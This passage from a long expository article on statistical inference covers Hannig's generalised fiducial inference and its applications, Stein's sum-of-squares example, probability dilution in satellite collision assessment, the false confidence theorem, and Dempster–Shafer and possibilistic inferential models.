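The sum over all pairs is 1/σ times a number that depends only on the data, and the constant c absorbs that number. J therefore acts as the right Haar prior 1/σ, and μ has a Student's t distribution. The Euclidean distance gives the same result.

### Generalised pivots

Once a computer has draws of μ and σ, it can calculate any function of them. One example uses Darwin's 15 pairs of plants. Under the normal model, the cross-fertilised plant would be taller in a share Φ(μ/σ) of all such pairs. The estimate of this share is 71%, and the middle 90% of its draws lie between about 53% and 84%.

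Samaradasa Weerahandi had developed a similar method by 1993. Unlike an ordinary pivot, Weerahandi's generalised pivot may also contain the observed values as fixed numbers. For μ/σ, one such pivot is

R = (x̄/s) · (S/σ) − (X̄ − μ)/σ,

where X̄ and S vary over repeated samples and x̄ and s are the values actually observed. The distribution of R does not depend on μ or σ, because S/σ and (X̄ − μ)/σ are pure noise. If one puts the observed values in place of X̄ and S, R reduces to μ/σ. The percentiles of R then serve as limits for μ/σ.

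According to Hannig, fiducial arguments can reproduce every generalised confidence interval that had been published when he and his colleagues made the comparison. Neither method's definition guarantees coverage, because the x̄ and s it treats as fixed change from one sample to the next. The limits for μ/σ happen to be exact, but those for μ + σ²/2, which determines the mean of a lognormal variable, are only approximate.

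### A distribution that no prior can produce

Hannig shows that a generalised fiducial distribution is a posterior only if J splits into a function of the data times a function of θ. Hannig and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. Suppose the observations are spread evenly between θ and θ², for some θ above 1, so that xᵢ = θ + (θ² − θ)Uᵢ with Uᵢ uniform between 0 and 1. Using the largest single error as the distance gives

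J(x, θ) = n · [(2θ − 1)x̄ − θ²] / (θ(θ − 1)).

The mean x̄ cannot be separated from θ in this expression. The data sets 2.5, 2.6, 4 and 2.5, 3.9, 4 show the effect. In both, θ must lie between 2 and 2.5, and the likelihood over that range is 1/(θ² − θ)³, so any given prior leads to the same posterior for both. But the generalised fiducial probability that θ is below 2.2 is 68.1% for the first and 67.8% for the second. The middle observation affects this probability even though it adds no information about θ once the smallest and largest are known.

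Rewriting the data in terms of the two extremes before applying the formula removes this defect. Hannig and colleagues tested both versions on samples of 1 to 250 observations with θ between 1.5 and 250, simulating 16,000 data sets for each of 72 combinations of sample size and θ. Intervals from both versions had their stated coverage, as did those from the reference prior, which has a complicated formula in this model. Intervals from a flat prior did not, and their coverage was worst for small samples and large θ. The distribution from the version based on the extremes was also concentrated slightly closer to the true θ than the others.

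Because J can depend on all the data, the method generally fails Lindley's test of consistency. Hannig's formula treats Lindley's observations of 1 and 5 symmetrically and gives c = 4.5 in the notation of the earlier table. The result no longer depends on their order, but updating it on a third observation by Bayes' theorem would not match a calculation from all three. Hannig describes a variant that builds J from only the first p observations and passes the test as long as the order of the data stays fixed. He chooses calibration over coherence, preferring the symmetric version because its small-sample coverage is usually much better.

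### What the theorems guarantee

The general results concern large samples. If the observations are independent and the model is smooth, the generalised fiducial distribution approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate as the sample grows. With one parameter, its variance approaches that of the estimate, 1/(nI(θ)). This kind of result, called a Bernstein–von Mises theorem, implies that the coverage of one-sided and equal-tailed intervals approaches the stated level.

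The proof relies on J being a sum over observations or groups of observations, so its average converges to a fixed function of θ. That function acts like a prior, but nobody could write it down in advance because it depends on the true parameter value. In the uniform example, x̄ approaches the midpoint between the true θ and its square. Hannig therefore likens J to an empirical Bayes prior. As the sample grows, the likelihood dominates J.

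Almost any smooth prior also yields asymptotically correct intervals, for the same reason. The theorem shows that the method is acceptable in large samples, but gives no grounds for preferring it to a posterior. Hannig and colleagues cite unpublished work in which, in some examples, a data-dependent J achieved a higher order of accuracy than fixed priors could. They also observe that fiducial intervals from small samples tend to be conservative yet short, and admit that existing theory does not explain why.

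The theorem also doesn't cover every region that has 95% fiducial probability. The regions must shift with the data in a consistent way, as one-sided and equal-tailed intervals do, which excludes a fixed region such as all displacements within 0.05 of zero. Coverage is exact at every sample size only in special cases, such as Fisher's one-parameter formula with a continuous statistic, or group models with regions that respect the group.

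### Ball bearings, survival times and sparse regression

For most practical problems, the evidence on how generalised fiducial inference performs in small samples comes from simulation. One of its first applications was to variance components. Suppose a factory measures 5 ball bearings twice each and wants to know φ, the variance of the true diameters. Repeated measurements of the same bearing give an estimate of σ², the variance of the measurement error. The mean square between bearings estimates σ² + 2φ. Subtracting the first estimate from the second and halving the result gives an estimate of φ.

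The fiducial draws of φ are calculated the same way, so some can be negative. If the mean square between bearings is twice the mean square within them, 23% of the draws are below zero. The basic recipe would discard these because a variance cannot be negative. For constrained parameters, Hannig and colleagues often recommend solving the equation without the constraint and then moving impossible values to the boundary, here zero.

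This choice affects coverage. If the bearings are identical, so that φ = 0, moving the negative draws to zero gives a 95% lower limit that is wrongly above zero in exactly 5% of experiments, while discarding them gives one that is always above zero and therefore always wrong. Hannig reports simulations with unequal numbers of measurements per bearing in which the fiducial intervals for φ had at least their stated coverage and were shorter on average than those of every other frequentist method then in the literature.

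Cisewski and Hannig extended the approach in 2012 to linear mixed models, which can contain several sources of variation. They treated each observation as rounded, so it was known only to lie within a small range. According to Hannig and colleagues, the resulting intervals performed as well in simulations as those from the best methods designed for each model, or better. Bayesian intervals based on a recommended prior were generally longer.

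A mixture of two normal populations is harder because nobody knows which population each observation came from. With 80 observations there are about 10²⁴ possible assignments, so Hannig used a Markov chain, which moves at random from one plausible assignment to another. In 1,000 simulated samples of 80, confidence limits had roughly their stated coverage at high and low levels but were less accurate near the middle. Intervals for the mixing proportion were often wider than necessary.

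The recipe can also estimate an entire distribution, as Cui and Hannig showed in 2019 for survival times. In such data some times are censored, meaning that observation stopped before the failure occurred. Suppose one machine fails after 2 years, a second is still working when it leaves the study after 3 years, and a third fails after 5. Let F(t) be the probability of failure by time t. Each machine has a hidden uniform number, and it fails when F reaches that number. A computer redraws the three numbers u₁, u₂ and u₃ and looks for a rising curve F that satisfies

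F(2) = u₁, F(3) < u₂, F(5) = u₃.

Such a curve exists only if u₁ is the smallest of the three, so a third of the draws are kept. Among these, the median of F(2) is 0.21. Each kept draw fixes F at 2 and 5 years but allows a range of curves in between, and Cui and Hannig choose one by interpolation.

Cui and Xie report that the resulting intervals kept their coverage in simulations where large-sample methods often had serious problems. The intervals were also often shorter than those from competing methods that kept their coverage. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2019), in *Discussion of 'Nonparametric generalized fiducial inference for survival functions under censoring'*, praise the method but note that the proof of coverage holds only in the limit of large samples. They also ask whether there is a natural or best way to choose among the possible curves.

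In sparse regression, only a few of many candidate variables affect the outcome, and which ones is unknown. Lai, Hannig and Lee (2014), in *Generalized Fiducial Inference for Ultrahigh-Dimensional Regression*, apply the method to this problem. Unmodified, the method tends to favour models with too many variables, so they add a penalty. With 100 observations and 1,000 candidates, going from two variables to three divides a model's weight by 10 for the extra parameter. The most natural version of the penalty also divides the weight by 333, because there are 333 times as many three-variable models as two-variable ones.

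Hannig and colleagues report that this approach beat competing methods in simulations and that it finds the correct variables in the limit, provided an initial screening has not removed them. But they describe the penalty as coming from outside and expressing a preference for simplicity, so a Bayesian could fairly call it a prior over models.

### The choices that remain

Hannig (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, states that the generalised fiducial distribution is not unique. It depends first on the choice of equation. For the students' marks, applying the recipe to the sample variances and covariance gives one or the other of Mauldon's two conflicting answers, depending on which test comes first in the equation.

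The measure of distance is a second choice, and even the units can affect the result. In Seidenfeld's example, one instrument measures the edge of a cube as 10 cm and another measures its volume as 1,000 cm³. If distance is the largest single error, J is 1 + 3θ², which is nearly the same as a flat prior on the volume. Recording the volume in cubic metres instead changes J to 1 + 0.000003θ², which is nearly a flat prior on the length. The same numerical tolerance now allows far larger errors in the volume, so the length reading has to fit almost perfectly. The estimated length moves by about 0.1 cm, which is small beside its standard error of 0.7 cm, but no scientist would expect a change of units to move it at all.

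Counts require a third choice because many parameter values can fit the same noise. After 3 successes in 10 trials, the success rate can be anywhere between the third and fourth smallest of ten uniform random numbers. Picking one of these two endpoints at random gives Efron's half-corrected distribution. Other rules give the posterior from Jeffreys' prior or from a flat prior, so these are also generalised fiducial distributions for the same count. Hannig compared five rules for samples of 3 to 1,000 trials. Picking an endpoint at random did best, Jeffreys' prior did almost as well, and the flat prior was clearly worst.

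As with Jeffreys' prior, the answer also depends on when the researchers planned to stop. Suppose the first success comes on the fourth trial. If they planned to continue until the first success, the half-corrected fiducial probability that the success rate is below 25% is 63%. If they planned exactly four trials, it is 47%, even though the two likelihoods are proportional. Hannig explains that the method uses nearby data that the equation could have produced, as well as the observed data. But it does not average over irrelevant experiments. In Cox's example, where one of two instruments is chosen at random, it uses only the precision of the instrument that took the reading.

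These choices bring back much of the non-uniqueness that troubled Fisher's critics. Hannig does not deny this, and says in the 2009 paper that he is not attempting a "paradox free theory of fiducial inference", which he thinks is impossible. He instead judges each procedure by its performance in repeated samples. He adds that the equation is sometimes given. In metrology, the science of measurement, an international guide requires laboratories to state how each measured value depends on the true quantity and the sources of error, and that statement can serve as G.

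Accepting several fiducial distributions for one parameter is reasonable for someone who wants good intervals, just as statisticians accept that a parameter can have several good estimators. But it gives up Fisher's aim of finding the one probability that the data justify. Even if the intervals have good coverage, a person cannot believe the same claim about a success rate with both 63% and 47% probability.

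Simulations are also limited because they cover only the parameter values that someone tries. Hannig and colleagues describe an application to the dose of a poison that kills half of the animals exposed to it. In the standard model, this dose is a ratio of two coefficients. Fieller's method sometimes gives an unbounded region for it, whereas the fiducial interval is always finite. In simulations, the fiducial interval compared well with the classical methods in both coverage and length. But as the previous section explained, no rule that always gives a finite interval can keep its coverage for such a ratio, so the fiducial interval's coverage must fail for some nearly flat dose–response curves.

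### Drawing future data instead

A recent variant replaces the redrawn noise with imaginary future observations. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2025), in *A New Look at Fiducial Inference*, argue that Hannig's equation can produce a distribution for θ but leaves its interpretation unclear. They start from Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem. An infinite sample would reveal the parameter exactly, so uncertainty about θ can be seen as uncertainty about the missing observations. A Bayesian can draw from the posterior by repeatedly predicting the next observation and updating, forever.

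Bissiri and colleagues do the same without a prior. They estimate θ from the n observations, draw the next observation from the model as if the estimate were correct, update the estimate, and repeat. The value the estimates settle on is one draw from what they call the Doob fiducial distribution. In their examples the sequence of estimates is typically a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the current one, and they prove that the sequence converges under certain conditions.

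For normal readings with standard deviation 1, let Tₘ be the mean of the first m readings, real or imaginary. Then

Tₘ₊₁ = Tₘ + Zₘ/(m + 1),

where Zₘ is a new standard normal error. The final value is normal around the observed mean, with variance 1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + …, which is always less than the usual 1/n. Bissiri and colleagues note that the two are close when n is large. For small n, the difference has a clear effect on coverage:

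| Readings | Usual standard deviation | Doob standard deviation | Coverage of the Doob 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.803 | 81.3% |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.628 | 85.6% |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 89.1% |

The exponential model behaves similarly. For ten waiting times that average one minute, Fisher's fiducial distribution for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.39 minutes, compared with 0.32 minutes for the Doob version.

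The intervals are too short because each prediction treats the current estimate as the true value. After m normal readings, the estimate has variance 1/m, so the next reading should have a predictive variance of 1 + 1/m instead of 1. With that correction, each step adds 1/m − 1/(m + 1) to the variance. The steps add up to exactly 1/n, which gives Fisher's fiducial distribution again and restores the 90% coverage.

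## When probability calculations give confident wrong answers

Fraser's example of a point on a plane showed that a joint distribution can give exact limits for each coordinate but inexact ones for the distance from the origin. With many parameters, the limits for a function like this distance can have almost no coverage.

### Stein's sum of squares

The standard example comes from Stein (1959), *An Example of Wide Discrepancy Between Fiducial and Confidence Intervals*. Suppose 100 instruments each take one reading of a different quantity, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The goal is to estimate the sum of the squares of the 100 true values. Suppose this sum is 100, as it is when every true value is 1.

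Each reading is a true value θᵢ plus an error eᵢ, so its square is θᵢ² + 2θᵢeᵢ + eᵢ². The middle term averages 0 and the last averages 1, so each squared reading exceeds θᵢ² by 1 on average. The observed sum of squares is therefore typically about 200, with a standard deviation of 24.5.

A flat prior, or Fisher's argument, gives each true value a normal distribution centred on its reading, and the resulting interval for each value has exact coverage. But drawing from these distributions adds new errors to the readings, which raise the sum of squares by another 100 on average. If the observed sum is 200, the distribution for the true sum centres on 300, with a standard deviation of 32 and a 95% lower limit of about 250. The calculation should have subtracted 100 from the observed sum, because the readings had already overstated the true sum by that amount.

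The lower limit should be right 95% of the time, but it is wrong for practically every sample, not just this one. It falls below the true sum of 100 only if the observed sum is below about 28, which is seven standard deviations under its average.

The prior looks neutral about each quantity, but it strongly favors large distances from the origin, where distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. This happens because 100-dimensional space has far more room at large distances than at small ones. Doubling the distance multiplies its prior density by 2⁹⁹. Maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, estimates the sum as 200, so its error is half as large.

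A calibrated answer starts from the distribution of the observed sum, which depends only on the true sum. The confidence that the true sum is at most q is the probability, if it equals q, of an observed sum at least as large as the actual one. The two methods compare as follows:

| Observed sum | Flat-prior 90% interval | Calibrated 90% interval | Confidence that the true sum is exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
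| 200 | 250 to 354 | 64 to 144 | Practically none |
| 90 | 153 to 230 | 0 to 15 | 75% |

An observed sum of 90 is unremarkable if all the true values are zero. Subtracting 100 gives −10, which is impossible, so most of the confidence falls at zero. As with the displacement in the section on confidence distributions, the 75% is a p-value, not a degree of belief.

Plante (1984) defends the fiducial interval in *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example*, pointing out that in large samples the same confidence set can belong to two rules, one with coverage near 0 and the other near 1. The fiducial rule's poor coverage therefore doesn't by itself discredit a particular interval. In this case, though, the data discredit it directly, because an observed sum as low as 200 would occur less than once in 100,000 samples if the true sum were 250 or more.

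### Noisier tracking, safer satellites

Probability calculations can give confident wrong answers even in two dimensions. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) found this in the way satellite operators assess collisions, which they describe in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*. A conjunction is a close approach between two objects in orbit. The objects pass each other so fast that analysts can reduce the problem to a plane at the moment of closest approach. Tracking data give an estimate of one object's position relative to the other on this plane. The objects collide if the true distance between their centres is less than R, their combined radius.

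The usual calculation puts a normal distribution around the estimated position and takes the share of it inside a circle of radius R as the probability of a collision. If the error has standard deviation σ in every direction, this share is largest when the estimate is exactly zero, and it then equals

1 − e^(−R²/(2σ²)).

When σ is ten times R, the computed probability of a miss is at least 99.5% whatever the tracking data are, even if they put both satellites at the same point. This minimum approaches 100% as the data get noisier. Analysts call this probability dilution.

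Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, show what it does to decisions. Operators commonly dismiss a conjunction if the computed collision probability is below 1 in 10,000. Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 estimates for two objects heading for a perfect collision, with a combined radius of 10 metres and an error of 100 metres. The rule dismissed 2% of them, which is 200 times the error rate that the threshold might suggest. The same calculation at other error levels gives:

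| Tracking error σ | Highest possible collision probability | Head-on collisions dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% | Below 0.01% |
| 100 m | 0.5% | 2% |
| 300 m | 0.06% | 18% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | All |

Better tracking can therefore make a harmless encounter look more dangerous for a while. As the tracking error shrinks, the computed collision probability first rises, sometimes alarmingly, and then usually falls once the data are precise enough to show a miss. Carpenter and colleagues mention the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example.

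The cause is the same as in Stein's example, but with two dimensions instead of 100. An error of 100 metres in each direction adds 20,000 square metres to the average squared distance, so two objects on a perfect collision course appear to be about 141 metres apart. The calculation then spreads probability around this estimate, which adds another 20,000 square metres.

### The false confidence theorem

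Balch and his co-authors regard dilution as one case of a general problem that they call false confidence, the frequent assignment of high probability to a false hypothesis. Their theorem covers any rule that turns data X into an ordinary probability distribution Π for θ, provided that the distribution has a bounded density. Fix any true value θ, and any numbers α and p between 0 and 1. Then there is a hypothesis A, a set of parameter values with positive volume, such that A does not contain θ and

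P(Π(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p,

where P refers to repeated samples generated with θ. Since α can be as close to 0 as one likes and p as close to 1, some false hypothesis gets almost all the probability almost all the time.

The proof takes a small ball around the true value and lets A be everything outside it, so A is false. For any data set, the density has a maximum, so the probability of the ball is at most that maximum times the ball's volume. This product shrinks to zero with the radius. The maximum may vary between data sets, but a small enough radius brings the ball's probability below α in at least a share p of them. In those data sets, A gets a probability of at least 1 − α.

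For the instrument with standard deviation 1, the density never exceeds 0.4, so the range within 0.05 of the true value gets a probability of at most 4%. The false hypothesis that θ lies outside this range therefore gets at least 96%, whatever the reading.

The result applies to Bayesian, fiducial and most confidence distributions alike, so a better choice of prior or pivot cannot prevent it. But it is more limited than its name suggests, because the hypothesis A depends on the true value, and someone who doesn't know θ cannot identify A in advance. The theorem also does not affect ordinary limits, so the instrument's 95% limits still have exactly 95% coverage. Finally, it concerns repeated samples at one fixed θ. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, accepts that there is no cause for concern when θ has a genuine proper prior and one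 judges the method by its average performance over that prior.

### Tiny sets and natural questions

The obvious objection is that the proof works by surrounding the truth with a tiny ball. Before a shot hits a wall, anyone would give it a probability near 1 of missing a particular square millimetre, yet it will hit one. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the mere existence of false sets with high probability is not alarming. Martin (2023), in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens*, says that most statisticians have dismissed the theorem for this reason.

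Whether the objection succeeds depends on how large the neglected sets can be. Carmichael and Williams consider a single observation that is uniform between 0 and θ, with Jeffreys' prior. If θ is 1, the range from 0.7 to 1.3 never gets a posterior probability above 46%. A second example adds another such observation, with its own upper limit, and concerns the product of the two limits. If the true product is 10, the range from 4 to 16 never gets more than 47%, so the false hypothesis that the product lies outside it always gets at least 53%. These ranges are wide, but 53% after two observations is hardly confident.

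The figures are more extreme when the unknown quantity is a ratio, such as the point where a regression line crosses zero. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (Martin, Singer and Williams, 2025) gives an example in which the line crosses zero at −3 and the false hypothesis is that it crosses above −1. With 25 observations and a standard prior, this hypothesis gets a posterior probability above 60% in about 90% of repetitions. With a calibrated method, that would happen in at most 40% of repetitions.

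Martin gives another example with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The true value is 10, but the posterior from ten observations usually puts nearly all its probability on values of 9 or less, even with a reference prior designed for this parameter. But a coefficient above 9 means that the mean is between 0 and 0.11 standard deviations. That range is about a third of the standard error of the mean, so the example is similar to the tiny ball in the proof.

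Stein's example answers the objection better. One region consists of every set of 100 possible values whose squares add up to less than 240. It contains the true values, and its volume is more than 100 trillion times that of the 95% confidence ball around the readings. Yet if the squares of the readings add up to 200, the flat prior gives this region a probability of only about 2%.

*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) gives a general result for normal measurements with the usual flat-prior posterior. Suppose the true point lies on the edge of a circle, and the hypothesis is that it lies outside. Over repeated samples, the posterior probability of the half-plane beyond the tangent at the true point is uniform between 0 and 1, as calibration requires. The outside of the circle contains this half-plane and more, so its posterior probability is always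 higher. The argument works for any convex region with a curved edge, in any number of dimensions.

For a circle of radius 1 and a standard error of 1, the false hypothesis always gets a probability above 60%. If the standard error is much smaller than the radius, the edge is nearly straight on the scale of the error, and the excess is small. Hypotheses with a straight edge, such as an upper limit on one coordinate or on a weighted sum of several, don't have this problem. Martin suspects that every other kind is at least mildly affected, but hasn't proved it.

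The satellite problem falls between the two sides of this dispute. A collision does occupy a tiny area compared with the tracking error, exactly as in the proof. But physics fixes the circle in advance, and it is the one region the operator cares about. The objection therefore disposes of the theorem as a general alarm but not of the cases where the small set matters. Martin adds that users of a posterior usually have no list of the questions it answers badly. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, concludes that methods based on ordinary probability have to limit the statements for which they promise reliability. (The next section describes methods that give up ordinary probability instead.)

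### A confidence distribution for the distance

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) reply in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* that a frequentist needs only a confidence distribution for the distance itself here, not a new kind of probability. They apply the calibrated solution to Stein's problem to a simplified satellite problem, which has two dimensions instead of 100.

In their example the combined radius is 2 and the true distance is 1.99, so the satellites will just collide. The error has standard deviation 2.5, and the measured distance is 5:

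| | Flat prior | Confidence distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 5.61 | 4.29 |
| 90% interval | 2.01 to 9.57 | 0.00 to 8.63 |
| Probability or confidence of a collision | 5% | 22% |

The Bayesian interval narrowly excludes the true distance. One chosen data set proves little, but Cunen and colleagues also simulated 100,000 data sets at each of several error levels. At every level, the confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only about 5% of data sets. With the flat prior, the posterior probability of a miss exceeded 95% more often as the error grew. Once the error is more than about three times the combined radius, that probability exceeds 95% for every possible data set.

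They conclude that calibrated confidence is never false confidence, but that is too strong. Their guarantee covers only statements of the form "the distance is at most r", with r chosen in advance. The true distance is in the range from 1.98 to 2.00, but the same confidence distribution gives that range very little confidence. It therefore gives nearly full confidence to the false hypothesis that the distance is outside that range.

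The 22% is the p-value for the hypothesis that the satellites will collide, not a probability of collision in the ordinary sense. It means that the data do not rule out a collision. About 14% of the confidence is on a distance of exactly zero. Carpenter and colleagues use a closely related p-value and report that it is often between 10% and 50% several days before an encounter, when tracking is poor. They warn against reading such figures as chances of a collision.

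An operator who manoeuvred every time would waste fuel and observing time on hundreds of false alarms a year. Low Earth orbit has dozens of conjunctions a day, but Carpenter and colleagues count only one collision, in 2009, as a failure to act on a real threat. They compared the two measures on 19,317 recorded encounters, shifting the positions to create one artificial hit and one artificial miss from each. The p-value caught more of the hits at the same false-alarm rate when the misses were near, and both measures did well when the misses were wide. Because the positions were artificial, they call for a much larger test on historical data before operators adopt the method.

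### What a realistic prior changes

A Bayesian can answer that the flat prior is at fault, and that anyone who knows something about the distance should include that knowledge in the prior. Andrew Gelman, a prominent Bayesian, makes a similar point in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015). He finds that probabilities derived from noninformative priors "tend to be too strong", and that adding real prior information usually gives weaker and more plausible conclusions.

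Stein's example supports this reply. Suppose the 100 true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the observed sum of squares is 200, the posterior for the true sum centres on 100, with a standard deviation of 12. Empirical Bayes can estimate the prior's variance from the readings. For example, an average squared reading of 2 suggests a variance of 2 − 1 = 1. With the variance estimated this way, the posterior always centres on the observed sum minus 100, which is the right correction. But the method treats the estimated variance as known, and if the true sum is fixed at 100, its 90% intervals contain that value only about 59% of the time.

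Satellite operators look only at objects that enter a screening region around the satellite, so Carpenter and colleagues tried a realistic prior that is uniform over this region and zero outside it. The results were usually almost the same as with the unlimited flat prior. With the bounded prior, the prior probability of a hit is the area of the collision circle divided by that of the region, typically about one in a million.

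If close approaches are spread this evenly, the standard calculation is correct on average. Among conjunctions with a computed collision probability of 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 1,000 will end in a collision. An operator with a tracking error of a kilometre who dismisses every conjunction will be wrong only about once in a million times. But that rate is an average over all conjunctions, and among those in which the objects are going to collide, the operator will be wrong 100% of the time.

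The calculated collision probability is very sensitive to the prior at short distances. In the example from Cunen and colleagues, a prior that is flat in the distance itself raises the probability from 5% to 20%, close to the calibrated 22%. But this prior is unrealistic. It makes a pass within 10 metres as likely as one between 1,000 and 1,010 metres. If the screening region has a radius of 10 kilometres, that implies one hit in every 1,000 conjunctions instead of one in a million.

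Estimating the prior from past data can also go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the squared distances of recorded conjunctions and obtained an average distance of 5.3 kilometres. They thought this was surprisingly small and might be the result of numerical problems. The fitted curve rises without limit near zero. For a combined radius of 10 metres, it implies that 3.6% of conjunctions are collisions, or about one a day.

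Bayesians who reply this way therefore concede that a flat prior is a definite assumption about distances, not an absence of information. The assumption is roughly right for satellites and badly wrong in Stein's example. Their reply also replaces a guarantee at every distance with one that holds on average over the prior, so it depends on a prior that describes how often each distance occurs. Satellite operators can look for one in their records, but the scientist in Efron's problem has no such records.

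## Inferential models: calibrated belief without additive probability

The false confidence theorem in the previous section applies to rules that turn data into an ordinary probability distribution for θ. Ordinary probability is additive, so if a hypothesis has probability 0.9, its negation has probability 0.1. An inferential model drops this requirement and gives each hypothesis a lower and an upper probability. The lower probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation may add up to less than 1. Martin, who developed the approach with Chuanhai Liu of Purdue University, motivates it in *Possibilistic inferential models* by pointing out that someone who knows nothing about θ in advance can only say that the prior probability of a hypothesis is "between 0 and 1".

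### Dempster's lower and upper probabilities

Arthur Dempster introduced pairs of numbers like these in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built them into a general theory of evidence in 1976. As Cuzzolin (2026) describes it in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, Dempster–Shafer theory uses probabilities for the answers to one question to derive what they imply about another. In statistics, the first question is what the noise was and the second is what θ is. The lower probability of a hypothesis, also called belief, is the total probability of the noise values that would make it certain. The upper probability, or plausibility, also counts the noise values that would leave the hypothesis possible.

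In the earlier example of 3 successes in 10 trials, the success rate θ lies between the third and fourth smallest of ten hidden uniform numbers. If we draw ten new numbers, this interval lies entirely below 0.5 in 82.8% of draws, lies entirely above it in 5.5%, and contains it in the other 11.7%. The hypothesis that θ is at most 0.5 therefore has a lower probability of 0.828 and an upper probability of 0.945, which includes the 11.7%. Generalised fiducial inference has to pick a point in each interval, but Dempster could assign the 11.7% to neither side of 0.5.

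With continuous data, often no probability is left uncommitted. If an instrument whose errors have standard deviation 1 reads 1.2, each possible error implies exactly one value of θ. The lower and upper probabilities that θ is above 0 are then both 0.885, which is Fisher's fiducial probability, so the problem of false confidence returns. Martin, Zhang and Liu (2010) point out in *Dempster-Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs* that a rule such as "reject a hypothesis if its upper probability is below 0.05" has no guaranteed error rate. They also note that exact hypotheses about many parameters can get upper probabilities too close to zero to be useful.

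They traced both problems to Fisher's premise that the noise keeps its distribution after the data are known. Their remedy was to weaken it by replacing each draw of the noise with a range of values. Suppose U is the noise on a scale from 0 to 1. The range extends from U a fraction ω of the way down to 0 and the same fraction of the way up to 1. For the reading of 1.2, this gives:

| Weakening ω | Lower probability that θ is above 0 | Upper probability |
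|---|---|---|
| 0 (Dempster and Fisher) | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| 0.25 | 0.847 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.770 | 1 |
| 1 (no information) | 0 | 1 |

Error rates are guaranteed for every hypothesis only if ω is at least 0.5. More weakening than that loses information without improving the guarantee.

### Associate, predict, combine

Martin and Liu (2012), in *Inferential models*, turned this idea into a general method with three steps. For the reading of 1.2, they are:

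1. Associate the data, the parameter and the noise. The reading is θ plus an error, so θ = 1.2 − e, where e is the error that actually occurred. Anyone who knew e would know θ.
2. Predict e with a random set. Draw a new error E from the normal distribution, and predict that e lies between −|E| and |E|.
3. Combine the prediction with the reading. If the prediction is right, θ lies between 1.2 − |E| and 1.2 + |E|.

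The lower probability of a hypothesis is the share of these random intervals that lie entirely inside it, and the upper probability is the share that overlap it. An interval lies entirely above 0 if |E| is less than 1.2, which has probability 0.77. Every interval contains 1.2, so they all overlap the positive values. The hypothesis that θ is above 0 therefore has lower probability 0.77 and upper probability 1, and its negation has lower probability 0 and upper probability 0.23.

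These numbers are calibrated because large errors are rare. A false hypothesis can have a lower probability of at least 0.95 only if at least 95% of the random intervals miss θ. An interval misses θ when |E| is smaller than the actual error, so at least 95% of them miss only if the actual error is among the largest 5%. A false hypothesis therefore has a lower probability of at least 0.95 in at most 5% of experiments.

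In *Inferential Models*, Liu (2026) says that inferential models differ from Fisher's approach in the order of operations. Fisher moved the distribution of the noise onto θ and then calculated probabilities for θ. An inferential model first calculates probabilities for the noise, whose distribution is known, and then moves only the result to θ.

Step 2 could use a different random set, such as one that predicts e is at most E, which makes θ at least 1.2 − E. The lower probability that θ is above 0 then rises to 0.885, and the calibration still holds. But the resulting sets of θ values have no upper limit, so they never support a claim that θ is below some value. The figure of 0.77 is lower because its model can support claims in both directions. A scientist who chose the direction after seeing the reading could double the error rate.

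### The possibility contour

Martin's later version needs no random set. It starts with the relative likelihood,

R(x, θ) = f(x | θ) / max f(x | t),

where the maximum is over all parameter values t. The relative likelihood is 1 for the value that fits the data best and smaller for the others. Martin then defines

π(θ) = P_θ{R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ)}.

This is the probability, if θ is the true value, of getting data that fit θ at least as badly as the observed data. For the normal reading, π(θ) = 2[1 − Φ(|x − θ|)], which is 1 at θ = 1.2 and 0.23 at θ = 0. A function with values between 0 and 1 and a maximum of 1 is called a possibility contour. The upper probability Π(H) of a hypothesis H is the largest value of π over H, and its lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its negation. For the hypothesis that θ is above 0, the lower probability is again 0.77 and the upper probability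 is again 1.

Because the method takes a maximum instead of adding up probability, the size of a hypothesis has no effect. Martin argues that data are compatible with a hypothesis if they are compatible with at least one value in it. He cites Fisher's 1930 remark that a likelihood "does not obey the laws of probability".

The central property, called validity, has a one-line proof. If H is true and θ is the true value, then

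P_θ{Π(H) ≤ α} ≤ P_θ{π(θ) ≤ α} ≤ α.

The first inequality holds because Π(H) is at least π(θ). The second holds because π(θ) is the distribution function of R(X, θ) evaluated at R(X, θ) itself, so it is uniform or tends to be larger than a uniform variable. The values of θ with π(θ) of at least α therefore form a confidence region with coverage of at least 1 − α. The argument applies to all true hypotheses at once, so the guarantee still holds when someone chooses a hypothesis after looking at the data.

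Shafer had proposed using the relative likelihood as the contour, without the second step. This is harmless for a single reading. But with 100 readings of 100 different quantities, the relative likelihood of the true values is typically around e⁻⁵⁰, so an uncalibrated contour would practically rule them out.

The satellite example shows how the contour avoids probability dilution. The measured distance was 5, the combined radius 2 and the tracking error 2.5. With these values, the flat prior gave a 5% probability of a collision. The nearest collision position is 3 units from the estimate, and the contour there is e^(−3²/(2 × 2.5²)), or 0.49. A collision therefore has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.49. As the tracking gets noisier, the upper probability rises towards 1 instead of falling towards 0 as the flat-prior probability does.

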